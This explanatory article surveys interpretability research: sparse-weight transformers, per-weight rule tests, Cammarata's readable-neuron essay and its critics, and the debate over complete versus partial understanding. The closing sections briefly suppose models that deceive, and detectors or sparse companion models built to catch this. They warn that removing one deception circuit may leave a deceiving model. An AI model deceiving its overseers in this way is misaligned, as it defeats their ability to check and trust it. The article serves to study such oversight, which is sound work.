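Gao and colleagues found that, among models of the same total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the models worse at predicting code. They call the best combinations of circuit size and predictive performance the capability-interpretability frontier. Along this frontier, a model can improve on one measure only by getting worse on the other.

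Larger models improved the whole trade-off between capability and readability. With the number of non-zero weights held fixed, a wider network predicted code better and had smaller circuits. A network with a million non-zero weights has 100 per neuron if it has 10,000 neurons, but only ten if it has 100,000, and training can place those weights in many more positions. But the team had trouble keeping models readable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the largest language models have trillions of weights.

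Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Computer chips multiply full tables of numbers efficiently, and zeros scattered through a table save little work. Gao and colleagues expect engineering to reduce the gap, but they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The pneumonia team, by contrast, gave up almost no accuracy to get a model it could read.

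The researchers therefore hope to use sparse models to study dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two. They gave the dense model a text that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they changed the channel for the type of mark from double to single, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close with a single mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect. The results suggest that the two models store some information in matching ways, but not that the dense model uses the sparse model's whole circuit.

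### Explaining one weight at a time

Gao and colleagues chose a task and then looked for its circuit. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead picked individual weights and asked when each one matters across all the kinds of text the model learned from.

Their program sets one weight to zero and records where in a collection of texts the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 short rules in Python that might describe them. One weight in a model trained on children's stories, for example, mattered mainly around verbs of speech such as "called" and "shouted".

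A good rule has to cover the places where the weight matters and leave out the places where it doesn't. Let L be the model's normal loss, or average prediction error, and D the increase in loss when the weight is zero everywhere. The researchers then restore the weight only where the rule applies, and call the resulting loss L(rule). The share of the damage that this repairs is

recovery = 1 − (L(rule) − L) / D

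Suppose the normal loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only where the rule does not apply should repair very little of the damage. If that lowers the loss to 2.009, it repairs 0.1. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, so it is 0.9. To pass, a rule must score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of all positions, since otherwise a rule that always applies would score well.

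| Model | Weights that pass on the text used to write the rule | Weights that pass reliably on ten samples of new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, children's stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model, children's stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense general model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. The paper's summary gives the interpretable share in sparse models as 12 to 31%, but the figures in the last column are lower because they come from the strictest test. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effect on predictions pass that test. The drop from the first column to the second shows how easily a description can fit the examples it was based on, particularly in dense models.

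Even in the best model, no short rule passed the test for 85% of the non-zero weights. A rule that did pass describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. The weights without such a rule may still have a simple role in combination with others, which a test of single weights could not detect.

### Cammarata's case that networks are already readable

There would be less reason to build sparse models if ordinary neurons were already readable, as Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026. He had helped establish the opposite view in a 2020 paper he co-wrote. The paper presented a neuron in InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, as a clear example of one with unrelated meanings, because the neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

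Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and foxes' faces, while rounded shapes move its activity in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times reports that it responds to pool tables but not to snail shells. Cammarata had studied the network for thousands of hours before he asked what the pictures had in common, and then he saw the answer in about five seconds. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that, according to a revision of 30 October, the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

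His alternative to superposition is "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron starts with one meaning and acquires related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", to apparently random characters in web addresses and to some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words in both.

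The two theories make different predictions. Under superposition, the meanings that share a neuron need not be related, because the network uses the same neuron for concepts that rarely occur together. If Cammarata is right, a patient investigator should usually find a link between the meanings.

Besides recounting neurons in GPT-2 XL, Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much larger open model from Alibaba. He counted each neuron's two poles separately, one for positive and one for negative activity. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related ones, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of weights, and thinks larger models are easier to read because their neurons have narrower meanings.

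Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, provide some independent support. They found that ordinary neurons describe a model's calculations about as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, so researchers may not need a second network to trace circuits. But a calculation can involve only a few neurons even if each has several meanings.

### Objections to the essay

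In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi considers the essay good work but warns against reading it as a jump from 1.7% of neurons to 90%. The 1.7% came from whole neurons in GPT-2 XL and the 90% from poles in Qwen3-32B. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron, and it has a single meaning even when the two sides detect unrelated things. Cammarata's later 70% for GPT-2 XL is a better comparison with the 1.7% because both concern the same model, although he had also changed his tools and his standard for a good explanation.

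Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks that standard is too loose and that several of the essay's neurons still look polysemantic. The neuron for "iy" illustrates the problem. Cammarata can explain how it came to respond to "do it yourself", but an engineer who knew it only by the label "iy" would not expect it to. Being able to predict from the description what the neuron will do with new text matters more than whether it has one meaning or two. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied such a test to every weight. Their low scores for dense models do not refute Cammarata, because a neuron in a dense model has thousands of small connections, and removing any one of them changes very little even if the neuron as a whole has a clear meaning.

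According to Head Topics, Nanda also says that researchers need to explain how neurons work together in circuits. If 3% of poles are unexplained and scattered at random, a calculation that passes through 20 poles has only about a 54% chance of avoiding the unexplained ones. Dense models may also be hard to follow even if their neurons are readable, because so many neurons contribute to each result. The circuits that Gao and colleagues found in dense models were 16 times larger than those in sparse ones, and this difference would remain even if every neuron had a perfect label.

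Reactions differed partly by profession. Dean Ball of OpenAI called the day perhaps one of the most important in the history of deep learning. Interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, first author on the sparse-model paper, mostly thought the essay was fine, according to a post that thezvi quotes. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis. He promised a companion paper with the technical details, but as of early November the work had not been peer reviewed.

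### Understanding all of a model or part of it

Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious interpretability, the attempt to explain completely how a model works, from pragmatic interpretability, the attempt to improve safety on particular tasks. Ambitious work might involve finding out what every neuron in a model does, while pragmatic work might only involve building a detector that warns when the model is about to write malicious code.

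Cammarata favours the ambitious aim and thinks it may be the easier of the two. He compares a network to a crossword, in which every answer makes the neighbouring ones easier to find. A researcher who looks only for "deception" may not find it, because the network's deceptive behaviour might come from many smaller parts, none of which matches the English word. The researcher would not know what those parts were until they had mapped the surrounding ones.

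Gao and colleagues think that understanding everything a leading model learned would be far too expensive. They suggest training a sparse model, connected to the large one by bridges, on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. This might support an argument that the large model is safe in that respect, though it would not explain the model as a whole.

Researchers can also test a partial explanation against other ways of doing the same job. If a detector based on a model's internal features catches fewer lies than a simple statistical method, a company should use the simple method. Several uses of sparse autoencoders failed such comparisons. There is, however, no agreed test for complete understanding. Gao and colleagues used circuit size as their measure, but they point out that a person can't always understand a small circuit.

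The value of a partial explanation depends on the claim it is meant to support. The account of bracket counting was enough to reveal a fault, and a programmer who knew about that fault could avoid long lists without understanding anything else in the network. But the account would not be enough to show that the model has no other faults. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of this research. A company that has removed one circuit for deception might wrongly conclude that its model no longer deceives anyone.

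Nobody knows whether people can completely understand a language model. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, has said that a large part of neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter" (quoted in *The Beauty of Something Grown*). Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) is far more hopeful, partly because researchers can measure everything inside a network and repeat any experiment, which biologists can't do with a living brain. But it concedes that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people will eventually be able to explain. Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that capable models do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. A complete and correct account of how a model does such a task could be too long for anyone to follow.
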